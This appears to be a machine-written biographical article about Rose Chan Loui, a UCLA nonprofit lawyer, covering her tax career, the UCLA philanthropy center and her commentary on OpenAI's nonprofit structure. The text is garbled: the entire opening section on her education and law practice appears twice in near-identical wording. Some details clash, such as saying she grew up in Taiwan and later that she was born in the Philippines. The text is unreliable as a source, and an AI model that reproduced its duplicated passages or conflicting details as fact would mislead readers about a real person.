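# Rose Chan Loui: nonprofit lawyer, UCLA Law center director and commentator on OpenAI

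## Education and law practice, 1982 to 2022

Rose Chan Loui is a Los Angeles lawyer who specializes in tax and nonprofit organizations. She is the founding executive director of the center on philanthropy and nonprofits at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Outside nonprofit law, she is known mostly for her commentary on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still heads the group. Since January 2024, Chan Loui has written and spoken about that charity's duty to its stated purpose now that the business under it has become so valuable. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, elected her a member, and its profile of her, *Rose Cecile Chan Loui*, mentions interviews with NBC's *Squawk Box*, the University of Chicago's *Capitalisn't* and 80,000 Hours.

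UCLA Law's list of her publications includes nothing on AI from before 2024. The older entries are about donor secrecy, foreign agents and how a nonprofit can lose its tax exemption.

Chan Loui grew up in Taiwan and first came to the United States as an international student at Stanford, where she earned a B.A. with distinction in communications and international relations in 1982. She earned her law degree in 1986 from New York University, where she was an editor of the *Law Review*. UCLA Law's *Rose Chan Loui* lists both degree years. Her biographies list her subsequent law jobs in order but without years.

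She started in the Los Angeles office of Latham & Watkins, a large law firm, where she worked on litigation and tax matters. She then joined the tax controversy group at ARCO, the oil company. Tax controversy covers disputes with tax authorities, from audit through administrative appeal to court. She next co-founded a tax controversy group at Deloitte, the accounting firm. The Mayor's Fund for Los Angeles' *Rose Chan Loui* describes her work at both ARCO and Deloitte as in-house, which is slightly odd for Deloitte because such a group at an accounting firm normally handles clients' disputes. Her last job before UCLA was as Of Counsel (a senior lawyer who is not a partner) at Rodriguez Horii Choi & Cafferata, a small Los Angeles firm with a nonprofit practice. The biographies don't name any clients or cases from these four jobs.

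### From audit to court

Tax disputes go through a fixed series of stages, and Chan Loui worked on all of them at ARCO. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) disputes a company's $10 million deduction, $2.1 million of tax is at stake at today's corporate rate of 21 percent.

A tax dispute begins with an examination, or audit. An agent asks for records, hears the company's explanation and proposes a change to the tax bill. If the company disagrees, it can file a written protest with Appeals, a separate office inside the IRS. Appeals can settle a case based on each side's odds of winning in court, which the examining agent generally cannot do. If both sides think the government has about a 60 percent chance of winning, a payment of around $1.26 million would be a natural settlement. Most of the lawyer's skill at this stage goes into building a factual record strong enough to change that estimate.

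If they can't agree, the IRS sends a formal notice of deficiency, and the company has 90 days to petition the Tax Court. It does not have to pay first. It can instead pay the $2.1 million, claim a refund and sue for it, either in a federal district court, where a jury is available, or in the Claims Court in Washington. These courts don't all follow the same precedents, so the choice of court can decide the case. ("Claims Court" is the name in her biography. Congress renamed it the Court of Federal Claims in 1992, but lawyers went on using the old name, so the wording doesn't date the job.)

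At Rodriguez Horii Choi & Cafferata, Chan Loui represented nonprofits, businesses and individuals in federal and state disputes. Besides disputes over money, charities can have disputes over their tax exemption. If the IRS refuses or withdraws a charity's exemption, the charity can go to court once it has exhausted its appeals inside the agency.

### Starting a charity

The firm had its origins in tax law. *A Whole Different Ballgame* (Gilchrist, 2013), a profile of the partner William Choi, traces the firm to late 1995, when Albert Rodriguez contacted Choi in Hong Kong and asked him to come home and help found it. Choi had spent six years in Latham & Watkins's tax department. He told Gilchrist that much of his work was deciding whether an organization qualified for tax exemption and, if so, under which of 20 or 30 kinds.

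## Education and law practice, 1982 to 2022

Rose Chan Loui is a Los Angeles lawyer who specializes in tax and nonprofit organizations. She is the founding executive director of the center on philanthropy and nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) law school. People outside nonprofit law know her mostly because of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still heads the group. Since January 2024, Chan Loui has written and spoken about that charity's duty to pursue its stated purpose now that the business under it has become so valuable. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, elected her a member, and its profile of her, *Rose Cecile Chan Loui*, mentions interviews with NBC's *Squawk Box*, the University of Chicago's *Capitalisn't* and 80,000 Hours.

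UCLA Law's list of her publications includes nothing on AI from before 2024. The older entries concern donor secrecy, foreign agents and the ways a nonprofit can lose its tax exemption.

Chan Loui grew up in Taiwan and first came to the United States as an international student at Stanford, where she earned a B.A. with distinction in communications and international relations in 1982. She earned her law degree in 1986 from New York University, where she was an editor of the *Law Review*. Both degree dates come from UCLA Law's *Rose Chan Loui*. Her biographies list the law jobs that followed in order but don't date them.

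She started at Latham & Watkins, a large law firm, in Los Angeles, where she worked on litigation and tax matters. She then joined the tax controversy group at ARCO, the oil company. Tax controversy work covers disputes with tax authorities, from audit through administrative appeal to court. She later co-founded a tax controversy group at Deloitte, the accounting firm. The Mayor's Fund for Los Angeles' *Rose Chan Loui* describes both the ARCO and the Deloitte work as in-house, though such a group at an accounting firm normally handles clients' disputes. Her last job before UCLA was as Of Counsel (typically a senior lawyer who is not a partner) at Rodriguez Horii Choi & Cafferata, a Los Angeles boutique firm that serves nonprofits. The biographies don't name any clients or cases from these four jobs.

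### From audit to court

Federal tax disputes go through a fixed series of stages, and at ARCO Chan Loui worked on matters at every stage. If a company deducts $10 million in one year and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) thinks it had no right to, $2.1 million of tax is at stake at today's corporate rate of 21 percent.

The process begins with an audit, in which an agent asks for records, hears the company's explanation and proposes a change to the tax bill. If the company disagrees, it can file a written protest with Appeals, a separate office inside the IRS. Appeals can settle a case based on the odds in court, which the examining agent generally cannot do. If both sides think the government would have about a 60 percent chance of winning, a payment of around $1.26 million would be a natural settlement.

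If they can't agree, the IRS sends a formal notice of deficiency, and the company has 90 days to petition the Tax Court. It does not have to pay first. It can instead pay the $2.1 million, claim a refund and sue for it, either in a federal district court, where a jury is available, or in the Claims Court. These courts don't all follow the same precedents, so the choice of court can matter a good deal. ("Claims Court" is the name in her biography. Congress renamed it the Court of Federal Claims in 1992, but lawyers went on using the old name, so the wording doesn't date the job.)

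Charities can have the same disputes over money, and they can also have disputes over their tax exemption. If the IRS refuses or withdraws a charity's exemption, the charity can challenge the decision in court after exhausting its appeals within the agency. At Rodriguez Horii Choi & Cafferata, Chan Loui represented nonprofits, businesses and individuals in federal and state disputes.

### Starting a charity

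The firm began in tax law. *A Whole Different Ballgame* (Gilchrist, 2013), a profile of the partner William Choi, dates its origin to late 1995, when Albert Rodriguez asked Choi to leave Hong Kong and help found it. Choi, too, had worked in tax at Latham & Watkins. He told Gilchrist that much of his job was working out whether an organization qualified for tax exemption and, if so, under which of 20 or 30 kinds.

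Chan Loui's part of the practice covered nonprofits from incorporation through daily operations. To start a charity for homeless families in Los Angeles, for example, the founders file articles of incorporation with the state. The articles set out a charitable purpose, the aim to which the law commits the organization's assets. The directors can amend the wording later, but in California the money and property the charity already holds generally stay tied to the purpose under which it received them. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court considered a charity that had leased out its hospital and meant to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court ruled that it could not, even though such clinics are plainly charitable, because the charity's purpose was to run a hospital.

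The residents then apply to the IRS to become a tax-exempt charity, called a 501(c)(3) organization after the section of the tax code. It pays no federal income tax on income from its charitable work, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. In return, it must serve charitable purposes and may not enrich private people. It can pay a director a fair salary for real work, but it cannot give her its surplus.

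A charity also needs a board. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. They have to inform themselves before they vote and put the organization ahead of their own interests. Directors of an ordinary company owe duties of the same name, but shareholders can sue them or vote them out. A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to the organization in light of its purpose, and the people who benefit from that purpose usually have no right to sue if the board fails in its duty.

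So enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who acts for the public as protector of charitable assets. Most California charities must register with the attorney general and report every year, according to the law firm Seyfarth, though religious organizations, schools and hospitals are exempt. One of Choi's cases (not Chan Loui's) illustrates this oversight. It concerned the Dodgers Dream Foundation, a charity controlled by Frank and Jamie McCourt, who then owned the baseball team. The question was whether its assets had benefited the public, the team or the McCourts. Choi worked out a resolution with the attorney general's office, and he told Gilchrist that most of it consisted of rules to keep the foundation independent of the team.

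Chan Loui specialized in advocacy and lobbying programs. Federal law bars a charity from supporting or opposing candidates, but lets it do some lobbying. Under the default rule, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities, a standard too vague to plan around. Many charities therefore elect a formula that limits lobbying spending to 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend on their exempt purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, and smaller shares after that, with a maximum of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $800,000 on its exempt purposes can spend $145,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, $36,250, can go to urging the general public to contact lawmakers.

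Someone then has to decide what counts as lobbying. A report on the causes of homelessness is not lobbying, but it probably becomes lobbying if it is mailed out with a request that readers press the city council to pass a particular ordinance. A program that staff see as public education can use up the lobbying allowance without anyone noticing.

### Donors, foreign agents and lost exemptions

Chan Loui's earliest listed article is "California Fights to Unmask Donors", a special report in the February 2013 issue of *The Exempt Organization Tax Review*. UCLA Law lists only the title. Judging from the date, the title most likely refers to a fight over $11 million that had peaked three months earlier.

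Federal law generally lets nonprofits keep donors' names from the public, but states may require more disclosure (Ballotpedia, *The Disclosure Digest*, 2019). California required more when a nonprofit spent money on elections, but *Combating Dark Money in California Politics* (Ford, 2014) describes a loophole called the "one-bite rule". If a group had spent less than $1,000 on California politics in the current year and the previous four, the law presumed that its donors had no reason to know their money would go there. The group could then make one contribution of any size without naming its donors, unless a donor had given specifically for that purpose.

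In 2012 an Arizona nonprofit, Americans for Responsible Leadership, gave $11 million to a committee that opposed a California ballot measure to raise taxes and supported another to stop unions from raising political money through payroll deductions. The state's campaign regulator went to court for the records. The day before the election, the group named two other nonprofits as the true source, but voters did not learn who was behind them. Legislators had already introduced two bills in response by January 2013, when Proskauer published *Proposed Legislation Would Require Nonprofit Organizations Participating in California Political Campaigns*. A settlement in October 2013 included a record $1 million fine, and a 2014 statute ended the one-bite rule.

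California's attorney general also required charities to file their major donors' names confidentially, but for a different reason. According to the law firm Venable (2015), the aim was to check whether a charity was pursuing a charitable purpose or committing fraud. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2021 by six votes to three. According to Taft's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California's Charity Donor Disclosure Law*, the majority found it too broad for the state's interest in preventing fraud and a burden on donors' freedom of association. The ruling left the attorney general's general authority over charities in place but removed one way of finding out who funds them. A title alone does not make clear which side Chan Loui took in 2013, if she took one.

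Her two articles on the Foreign Agents Registration Act appeared in the journal *Taxation of Exempts*. The first, in 2020, is subtitled "It May Apply to You", and the second, in 2024, "Noncompliance Could be Costly". Again the titles are the only public guide to the argument, but they fit the law well. Congress passed the Act in 1938 to counter foreign propaganda. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2020) summarizes the Act as requiring people and organizations that act in the United States as "agents" of a "foreign principal" to register with the government and keep records open to inspection.

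Both terms cover more than a charity's staff would expect. A foreign principal can be a private person or a company as well as a government, and the Act has no general exemption for nonprofits, which Venable (2010) said surprises many of them. If a charity takes a grant from a foreign ministry and, at the ministry's request, runs a campaign about American policy toward that country, it may have to register even if the whole campaign is true.

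The Act exempts those who do "only" religious, academic or scientific work, and Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022) warned that political activity can forfeit the exemption. The Act can reach a group whose funding comes "in major part" from a foreign principal, but no rule defines how much that is. In Caplin & Drysdale's *Matthew Sanderson Weighs in on Recent Advisory Opinion From DOJ* (2020), Sanderson, a lawyer at that firm, guessed that it meant just over half.

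How much this matters depends on whether the government enforces it, and enforcement policy has shifted back and forth. According to FARA.us, the attorney general effectively shelved most enforcement in February 2025. That September, the president directed the Justice Department to use the Act again in a memorandum on political violence. WilmerHale's *What Foundations and Other Nonprofits Need to Know* (2025) called this directive "somewhat surprising".

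In May 2026 the Guardian quoted Chan Loui in a story unrelated to OpenAI, *A California mayor pleaded guilty to acting as an agent for China* (2026). Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, near Los Angeles, had agreed to plead guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China, partly by running pro-Beijing articles on a website for the local Chinese American community. Chan Loui said that content makes no difference under the law "as long as you think it will influence the public's opinion".

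That is a fair short version of the Act, except that the opinion has to concern public policy or the interests of a foreign government or party, and a criminal conviction requires a willful violation. It doesn't really describe Wang's case, though, because prosecutors charged her under a different statute, Section 951 (*Former CA Mayor Pleads Guilty to Acting as a Chinese Agent*, 2026). Section 951 covers people who act for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, whether or not they try to influence anyone's opinion.

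While in practice, Chan Loui co-wrote an update to the chapter "Suspension, Forfeiture, and Revocation of Tax-Exempt Status" in *Advising California Nonprofit Corporations*, a guide for lawyers. A nonprofit automatically loses its IRS exemption after three years without filing a required return, and California can suspend a corporation's legal powers over missing filings or unpaid tax. A nonprofit can also lose its exemption after an audit, for instance because insiders have enriched themselves or it has backed a political candidate. A charity that loses its exemption starts to owe tax, and its donors lose their deductions. State law still commits its assets to the charitable purpose, and the attorney general can enforce this.

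### On the board

Chan Loui has also served as a volunteer director, a role in which she has to take this kind of advice. She chairs the boards of East West Players, an Asian American theater in Los Angeles, and the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, which covers the nonprofit world. She is vice-chair of the Mayor's Fund, a charity that works to reduce homelessness, and was for a time its interim chair. The Fund also mentions her earlier service in education, senior housing and the arts. The biographies list these titles without describing any decision she took part in, so they show long exposure to governance but little about how she practices it. In December 2022 she spoke on a panel about fiduciary duties at the Western Conference on Tax-Exempt Organizations.

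## Building a nonprofit law center at UCLA, 2021 to 2026

Chan Loui had just joined UCLA when she spoke at that conference. Her new employer, the law school's Program on Philanthropy and Nonprofits, was one of the two hosts and was then little more than a year old.

UCLA Law (2021) announced the program on September 21, 2021, with a $3.7 million gift from Lowell Milken, a businessman, philanthropist and 1973 graduate of the school. The program started inside the Lowell Milken Institute for Business Law and Policy, which he had launched with $10 million in 2011. Joel Feuer, the institute's executive director, said the program was Milken's idea. Jill Horwitz, a UCLA professor of nonprofit and health law, became its faculty director. She had recently been the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's Restatement on charities, which sets out the rules American courts apply to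 them.

Chan Loui arrived in late 2022. Lowell Milken says on his website that programming began "in earnest" with her work with Horwitz, so the program probably did fairly little in its first year. In the fall of 2023 he agreed to give more, and the program left the institute and became its own center. UCLA Law dates the center to October 2023. It was publicly announced on January 11, 2024, as the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits.

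Accounts differ on how much he gave the second time. In its launch announcement, UCLA Law credited "an $8.05 million gift" with making both the program and the center possible. Taken literally, this means he gave $8.05 million in total, $4.35 million of it in the second gift. But Lowell Milken (2024) published a nearly identical text that lists $3.7 million in 2021 and a "new" $8.05 million, for a total of $11.75 million. UCLA Alumni's *The Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits* gives the same two figures, and the student newspaper also called the $8.05 million "additional".

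UCLA's running totals for Milken's giving to the law school also support the larger figure. The total rose from more than $20 million in 2021 to more than $30 million in January 2024, and a second gift of $8.05 million accounts for more of that rise than one of $4.35 million. Most likely, the second gift was $8.05 million and the launch announcement conflated it with the first.

Horwitz said the money let the school concentrate on students instead of fundraising, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA Law launches the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits*. Before it became a center, the program also received $100,000 from ECMC Group, an education company, for a lecture series.

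### Why a center

Milken's reason was the wealth that baby boomers are about to leave behind. The 2021 announcement put it at tens of trillions of dollars, some of it going to charities and family foundations. Federal law generally requires a family foundation to pay out about 5 percent of its investments each year, or around $2.5 million for a foundation with $50 million, and forbids most business dealings between the foundation and the family. Families need lawyers to advise them on these rules, and Chan Loui told UCLA Alumni that many lawyers who do such work are near retirement and that the field has not been training replacements.

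Horwitz gave the Daily Bruin a different reason: many law students don't know nonprofit law exists. They say they want to work on the environment, civil rights or health care. Many lawyers in those areas become the in-house expert on nonprofit governance, and the center could prepare them for that role. Neither she nor Chan Loui cited figures on how many nonprofit lawyers the country has or needs, so the case for a shortage rests on their experience in the field.

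Students who do know about the field often think they can't afford to enter it. Chan Loui responded that the pay falls well short of a big-firm partner's but supports "a solid lifestyle". She also warned that there is no set path. Most nonprofit lawyers start at a firm, in government or in public interest work and move over later. She herself moved from corporate tax after volunteering on nonprofit boards and finding that she liked the sector.

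The center justifies its work with a less optimistic account of giving than Milken's. According to UCLA Law Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits' *About CPN*, nonprofits made up 5.6 percent of the US economy in 2022, but the number of donors fell by 10 percent that year. Only 31 percent of nonprofits reported any advocacy or lobbying, a much smaller share than 20 years earlier, and their staffs generally understood the rules on it less well than in 2000. Those rules fall within Chan Loui's old specialty. She taught a workshop on advocacy law in February 2024 and ran a session that October on what charities may do during an election season.

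### Who does what

Chan Loui is the center's most senior staff member. She designs and runs its programs and operations, which includes a good deal of event management. She and the program manager did most of the logistics for the 2024 Western Conference on Tax-Exempt Organizations. In late November 2026 the center listed only four people besides its three leaders: a temporary manager, a research assistant, a communications coordinator and a student assistant.

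Chan Loui's teaching has consisted of workshops and guest lectures. Horwitz taught UCLA's regular introductory course on nonprofit law, which covers state law and tax law, and had expanded it by the time the center opened.

As faculty director, Horwitz provides what the center calls "intellectual leadership". By October 2025 the center's news page described her as an expert at both Northwestern and UCLA. By August 2026 UCLA Law listed her as professor emerita, though she remains the center's founding faculty director.

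Ellen Aprill, the senior scholar in residence, is a tax scholar and professor emerita at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles who writes and teaches about tax-exempt organizations. She told the Daily Bruin that she sometimes tries to persuade the IRS and the Treasury to adopt or drop a rule. In 2025 reporters often asked her about President Trump's threats to Harvard's tax exemption, or about whether churches may endorse candidates. Nearly all of Chan Loui's interviews that year were about OpenAI, which the three have also written about together.

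### The Western Conference

The center's largest regular event, the Western Conference on Tax-Exempt Organizations, is much older than the center. Aprill co-founded the conference, which began at Loyola around 1996. UCLA became a partner in 2014, according to the Lowell Milken Institute's *2014 Western Conference on Tax-Exempt Organizations*. The program had taken over UCLA's share of the hosting by December 2022, and Chan Loui, Horwitz and Aprill have co-chaired the planning.

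It is a working conference for lawyers, accountants and in-house staff. More than 150 people, including students, attended in 2024, followed by nearly 150 professionals in 2025 and nearly 175 attendees in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 conferences sold out. A standard ticket in 2026 cost $1,100, more than most students can afford, but in 2024 sponsors paid for 20 students from UCLA and Loyola to attend.

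The 2024 program, set out in the center's *27th Annual Western Conference on Tax-Exempt Organizations*, included a panel on gifts of businesses, for example. Chan Loui had already organized two events on that subject in 2023. The tax on such a gift can depend on its timing. If a founder gives a charity $10 million of stock that cost her almost nothing and the charity later sells it, she generally owes no tax on the gain. But if she waits to give the stock until the sale of the company is practically certain, the IRS can tax her on nearly the whole $10 million as though she had sold the stock herself, even though the charity receives the money.

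Horwitz moderated another panel, where a lawyer from the California attorney general's office and two private lawyers discussed conflict among board members. Chan Loui spoke on nonprofits that work abroad and introduced a lunch talk on whether nonprofits can save journalism.

By March 2026, the center's conference program had become more political. The program for its *29th Annual Western Conference on Tax-Exempt Organizations* lists a session called "Reconsidering Bob Jones". In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court let the IRS revoke the tax exemption of a university that banned interracial dating, because a charity may not act against fundamental public policy. Charities now face the question of whether a hostile administration could use that reasoning against their diversity programs. Aprill and her co-authors have argued that the decision limits the IRS's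 power over such programs rather than extending it.

### Arts groups and law students

The center started the arts conferences, but not the Western Conference. The first arts conference, on February 2, 2024, brought 150 arts professionals and funders to UCLA. Maria Rosario Jackson, then chair of the National Endowment for the Arts, argued that the arts should not be treated in isolation from health, education and the environment. The day also included Chan Loui's advocacy workshop. Attendees urged the center to hold the conference every year, according to the center's *Crafting A Thriving Nonprofit Arts Sector*.

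The center's nonprofit arts conference in May 2025 was about leadership in uncertain times. One speaker, the lawyer Douglas Mirell, explained how the First Amendment protects artistic expression (Nolan Heimann's *Doug Mirell on First Amendment Protections for the Arts*). The third conference, in May 2026, was free. Chan Loui and Casey Summar, who manages a firm of nonprofit lawyers, were to cover recent changes in the law and how arts groups could respond. The center's *3rd Annual Nonprofit Arts Conference* also lists a discussion of how a Los Angeles museum handled the legal, funding and security risks of an exhibition about monuments, and a session on AI with Robert Stein, chief information officer of the National Gallery of Art.

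Chan Loui, who chairs a theater's board, has also taught law students how to be directors. Charities often invite lawyers onto their boards, and her workshop in the fall of 2024 covered the role in three lunchtime sessions. The third used hypothetical cases about what to check before joining a board. The center's *Effective Nonprofit Board Leadership* lists the budget, the donors' contributions, and the policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and keeping documents as things to check.

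The session also covered a problem specific to lawyers who serve on boards. Suppose a theater's board is about to sign a lease, and another director asks the only lawyer on the board whether it looks all right. She glances at it and says yes. She meant it as a fellow director, but the others may have taken her answer as legal advice, and she could face a malpractice claim if the lease goes badly. The workshop's advice was to establish early and clearly which role the lawyer will fill.

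Career panels showed students what the work is, which was the other need Horwitz had described. Chan Loui moderated panels on foundations and arts organizations in 2023, and on law firms and universities in 2024. For the arts panel she brought in the top lawyers of the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, the Skirball Cultural Center and the Los Angeles Philharmonic. The law-firm panel included Dwayne Horii, a partner at her old firm. The center has not published attendance for the panels or the workshop, or the number of students who went on to work in the field, so it is hard to tell how much the center has eased the shortage Chan Loui described.

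### AI, the American Law Institute and a change of name

On April 7, 2025, Chan Loui chaired the center's half-day conference on nonprofits and AI. Many charities were then deciding whether and how to use AI, and the center's Bluesky posts describe the subject as AI's effect on the nonprofit sector, "from ethical dilemmas to legal challenges and innovative applications". The posts do not list the speakers or describe the discussion. Nine days later, Chan Loui and Aprill took part in a lunch talk on OpenAI's structure and Elon Musk's legal challenges to it (UCLA Law's *Open AI*).

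The American Law Institute announced its new members on December 23, 2025. The Faculty Lounge's *ALI Elects New Members* (2026) lists Chan Loui among the law professors, although her post at the center is administrative. Her election brought the number of institute members on UCLA Law's faculty to 19, according to the school's *Rose Chan Loui is elected to the American Law Institute* (2026). Members can comment on the institute's drafts, which courts and legislatures often rely on. She planned to join the members' group advising the institute's project on artificial intelligence.

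In July 2026 she sat on a panel in Manila about the ethical, legal and regulatory implications of AI. She was born in the Philippines, and her family later lived in Taiwan. UCLA Law lists the panel but doesn't report what she said.

The center changed its name later that year. In August 2026 its home page still used the name Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits and listed the center and Loyola as hosts of the March 2027 Western Conference. By November the center's *30th Annual Western Conference on Tax-Exempt Organizations* listed the hosts as the UCLA Law Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits, Loyola and Northwestern's law school. The center had also replaced its abbreviation, LMPN, with CPN. The law school's website included Milken in its list of advisers in August, but the list on the center's website in late November did not. Neither site gives a reason for the new name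 or the exact date of the change.

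## From OpenAI's board crisis to public commentary, 2023 to 2024

The center was about a month old when the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on November 17, 2023. The directors said he had not been candid with them. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, investors objected, and the board reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had voted him out then left the board.

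Some details of that week emerged only in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that by November 18 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing a new company for Altman and any staff who followed him. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible and "changed the calculus" for the board. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others, though OpenAI's current chairman said the outgoing directors technically made the appointments.

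Most coverage at the time was about Altman. Chan Loui later told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, that people kept asking who OpenAI's directors were and what they knew about AI. She and her colleagues instead reacted with "Wait, they're a nonprofit board!"

### The charity's side of the story

Ellen Aprill, Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz first made that case in "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI", which UCLA Law lists as published in *Tax Notes Federal* on January 8, 2024. The next day, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) urged California's attorney general to investigate whether he should seek to dissolve the OpenAI nonprofit. On March 5, the three published a shorter version of their article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which Columbia Law School runs for business lawyers, and in it they asked only that some government authority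 stay alert.

In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) argued that the press had focused on the wrong actor. They described OpenAI as a group of entities built to advance a charity's legal purposes, with directors who owed their duty to that charity. Most of the directors who removed Altman had no stake in the for-profit side. They seemed worried that they could no longer supervise him well enough to tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes. If so, the three wrote, the directors were acting responsibly. The article takes no position on whether Altman had misled anyone. The three also discounted the employees' protest letter because its signers stood to gain from a company reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

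This explains the firing better than it explains Altman's return. If the staff really were about to leave, a director loyal to the charity could reasonably have decided that taking Altman back would do less harm than losing them. Toner's testimony suggests that at least some board members reasoned that way.

The three expected more trouble, since a new board might try to dissolve the charity or rewrite its purposes to suit the business. Either way, the existing assets would have to stay in charitable use, and courts in Delaware and California generally tie such assets to the charity's own purposes. But regulators were short of money, and the three wrote that protecting the charity's interests was "likely to be a heroic task".

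### How the 2019 structure worked

OpenAI's 2015 Delaware certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. Its California registration has the better-known line about advancing digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Chan Loui treats the Delaware wording as the legal purpose and the California wording as closer to an aspiration. The difference matters in practice because a charity whose purpose is to fund research can argue that it has to raise the money somehow.

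By 2019 OpenAI had raised $130 million in donations toward a goal of $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions for computing and staff, and that it was setting up a "capped-profit" company to attract investors. The nonprofit formed a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, in which employees and investors could hold a share of the profits without running the business. A company wholly owned by the nonprofit, OpenAI GP LLC, ran the partnership as its general partner. The partnership had a subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, which carried out the operations and in which Microsoft invested. OpenAI GP LLC also managed the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's board could control every level, regardless of who had invested.

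Fortune (2024) traces OpenAI's hybrid structure mainly to a change in 1998, when the IRS began letting struggling nonprofit clinics partner with for-profit competitors if the nonprofit kept final control. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, applied the same test of nonprofit control to the 2023 crisis. It interpreted the board's power to remove Altman over Microsoft's objection as the clearest evidence that the structure was legally proper.

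Charities have long owned businesses. Chan Loui gave the example of a charity that owns a spaghetti factory. The factory pays tax because pasta is unrelated to the charitable purpose, and the remaining profit goes to the charity. A charity usually owns all or nearly all of such a business, but OpenAI had taken in so much outside money that, Chan Loui said, the investment "completely" engulfed the nonprofit. The nonprofit's filing for 2022 showed about $19 million in assets. By the fall of 2024, investors valued the company at $157 billion, more than 8,000 times as much.

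### Five protections

In August 2024, after Musk had sued OpenAI for the second time, Chan Loui (2024) published *OpenAI's structure raises questions about protecting its charitable mission* in a Los Angeles legal newspaper. The column lists five features meant to tie the business to the charity's purpose: the nonprofit controls the business, the nonprofit's directors must serve its purpose, a majority of them must be independent, investors' profits are capped, and Microsoft's rights do not extend to AGI. Most of the column is about how these protections could fail.

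She questioned nonprofit control the least, and later testimony suggests it was weaker than she could have known. At one point, Microsoft had contributed 98 percent of the for-profit entity's capital. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft executive acknowledged at the 2026 trial that the company also had effective approval rights over major transactions, though he said it had never refused a request.

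Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and the subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". But the directors had to enforce that commitment, and Chan Loui pointed out that the academic and policy experts on the board had left. Departing employees, including the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, were saying that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety.

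OpenAI defined an independent director as one who held no equity in it. Under the 2019 rules, only directors without equity could vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman had no direct equity, so he counted as independent. Musk alleged in his complaint that Altman had large interests in companies that did business with OpenAI. Chan Loui observed that if this was true, Altman didn't need equity to profit from OpenAI's success.

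Under the profit cap, any profit above a set return to investors went to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times the investment, an investor who put in $1 million could keep up to $100 million. Chan Loui wondered whether that was much of a cap, since the value of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, had grown only around 30-fold in five years.

The last protection was that Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology short of AGI. The nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, though nobody knew how to make that judgment. Microsoft would gain from a late declaration and the nonprofit from an early one. Musk's lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 agreement had already extended Microsoft's access to AGI. If so, the protection had been weakened before Chan Loui wrote about it. But in 2026 the two companies removed a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models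 after AGI, so the protection probably still had some force in 2024.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In the fall of 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion. It had reportedly agreed to restructure within two years or repay the money with 9 percent interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. Under the restructuring, the nonprofit would survive but lose control of the business, and investors wanted their profit caps removed. That October, Chan Loui organized "Nonprofit in Name Only", a breakfast panel on OpenAI at UCLA. In November she gave a long interview to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours.

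The business was to become a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Chan Loui told Wiblin that the company's public goal is aspirational, and nothing like a binding commitment under tax-exempt or nonprofit law. She said she was not an expert on the form, but understood that such companies file a yearly report on the good they have done. She thought people saw these reports mostly as public relations.

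Her account is roughly right. Delaware's statute is firmer than she suggested in requiring directors to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, but looser in requiring only a report to shareholders every two years. Only shareholders with a sizable holding can sue over the balancing. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that later opposed the restructuring, noted that the directors would have no primary duty to the charitable mission unless the company's certificate gave them one.

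### What the nonprofit was owed

The serious debate was over how much the nonprofit should get. Chan Loui told Wiblin that she was no expert and that working out the price was a job for investment bankers, then gave the figures she had heard. They ranged from $37 billion, close to the $37.5 billion stake that OpenAI reportedly planned to give the nonprofit, to about $80 billion, or half of $157 billion. The half was based on her inference that the nonprofit had a right to at most 50 percent of the profits, since it had reported no "controlled entities" in a tax filing.

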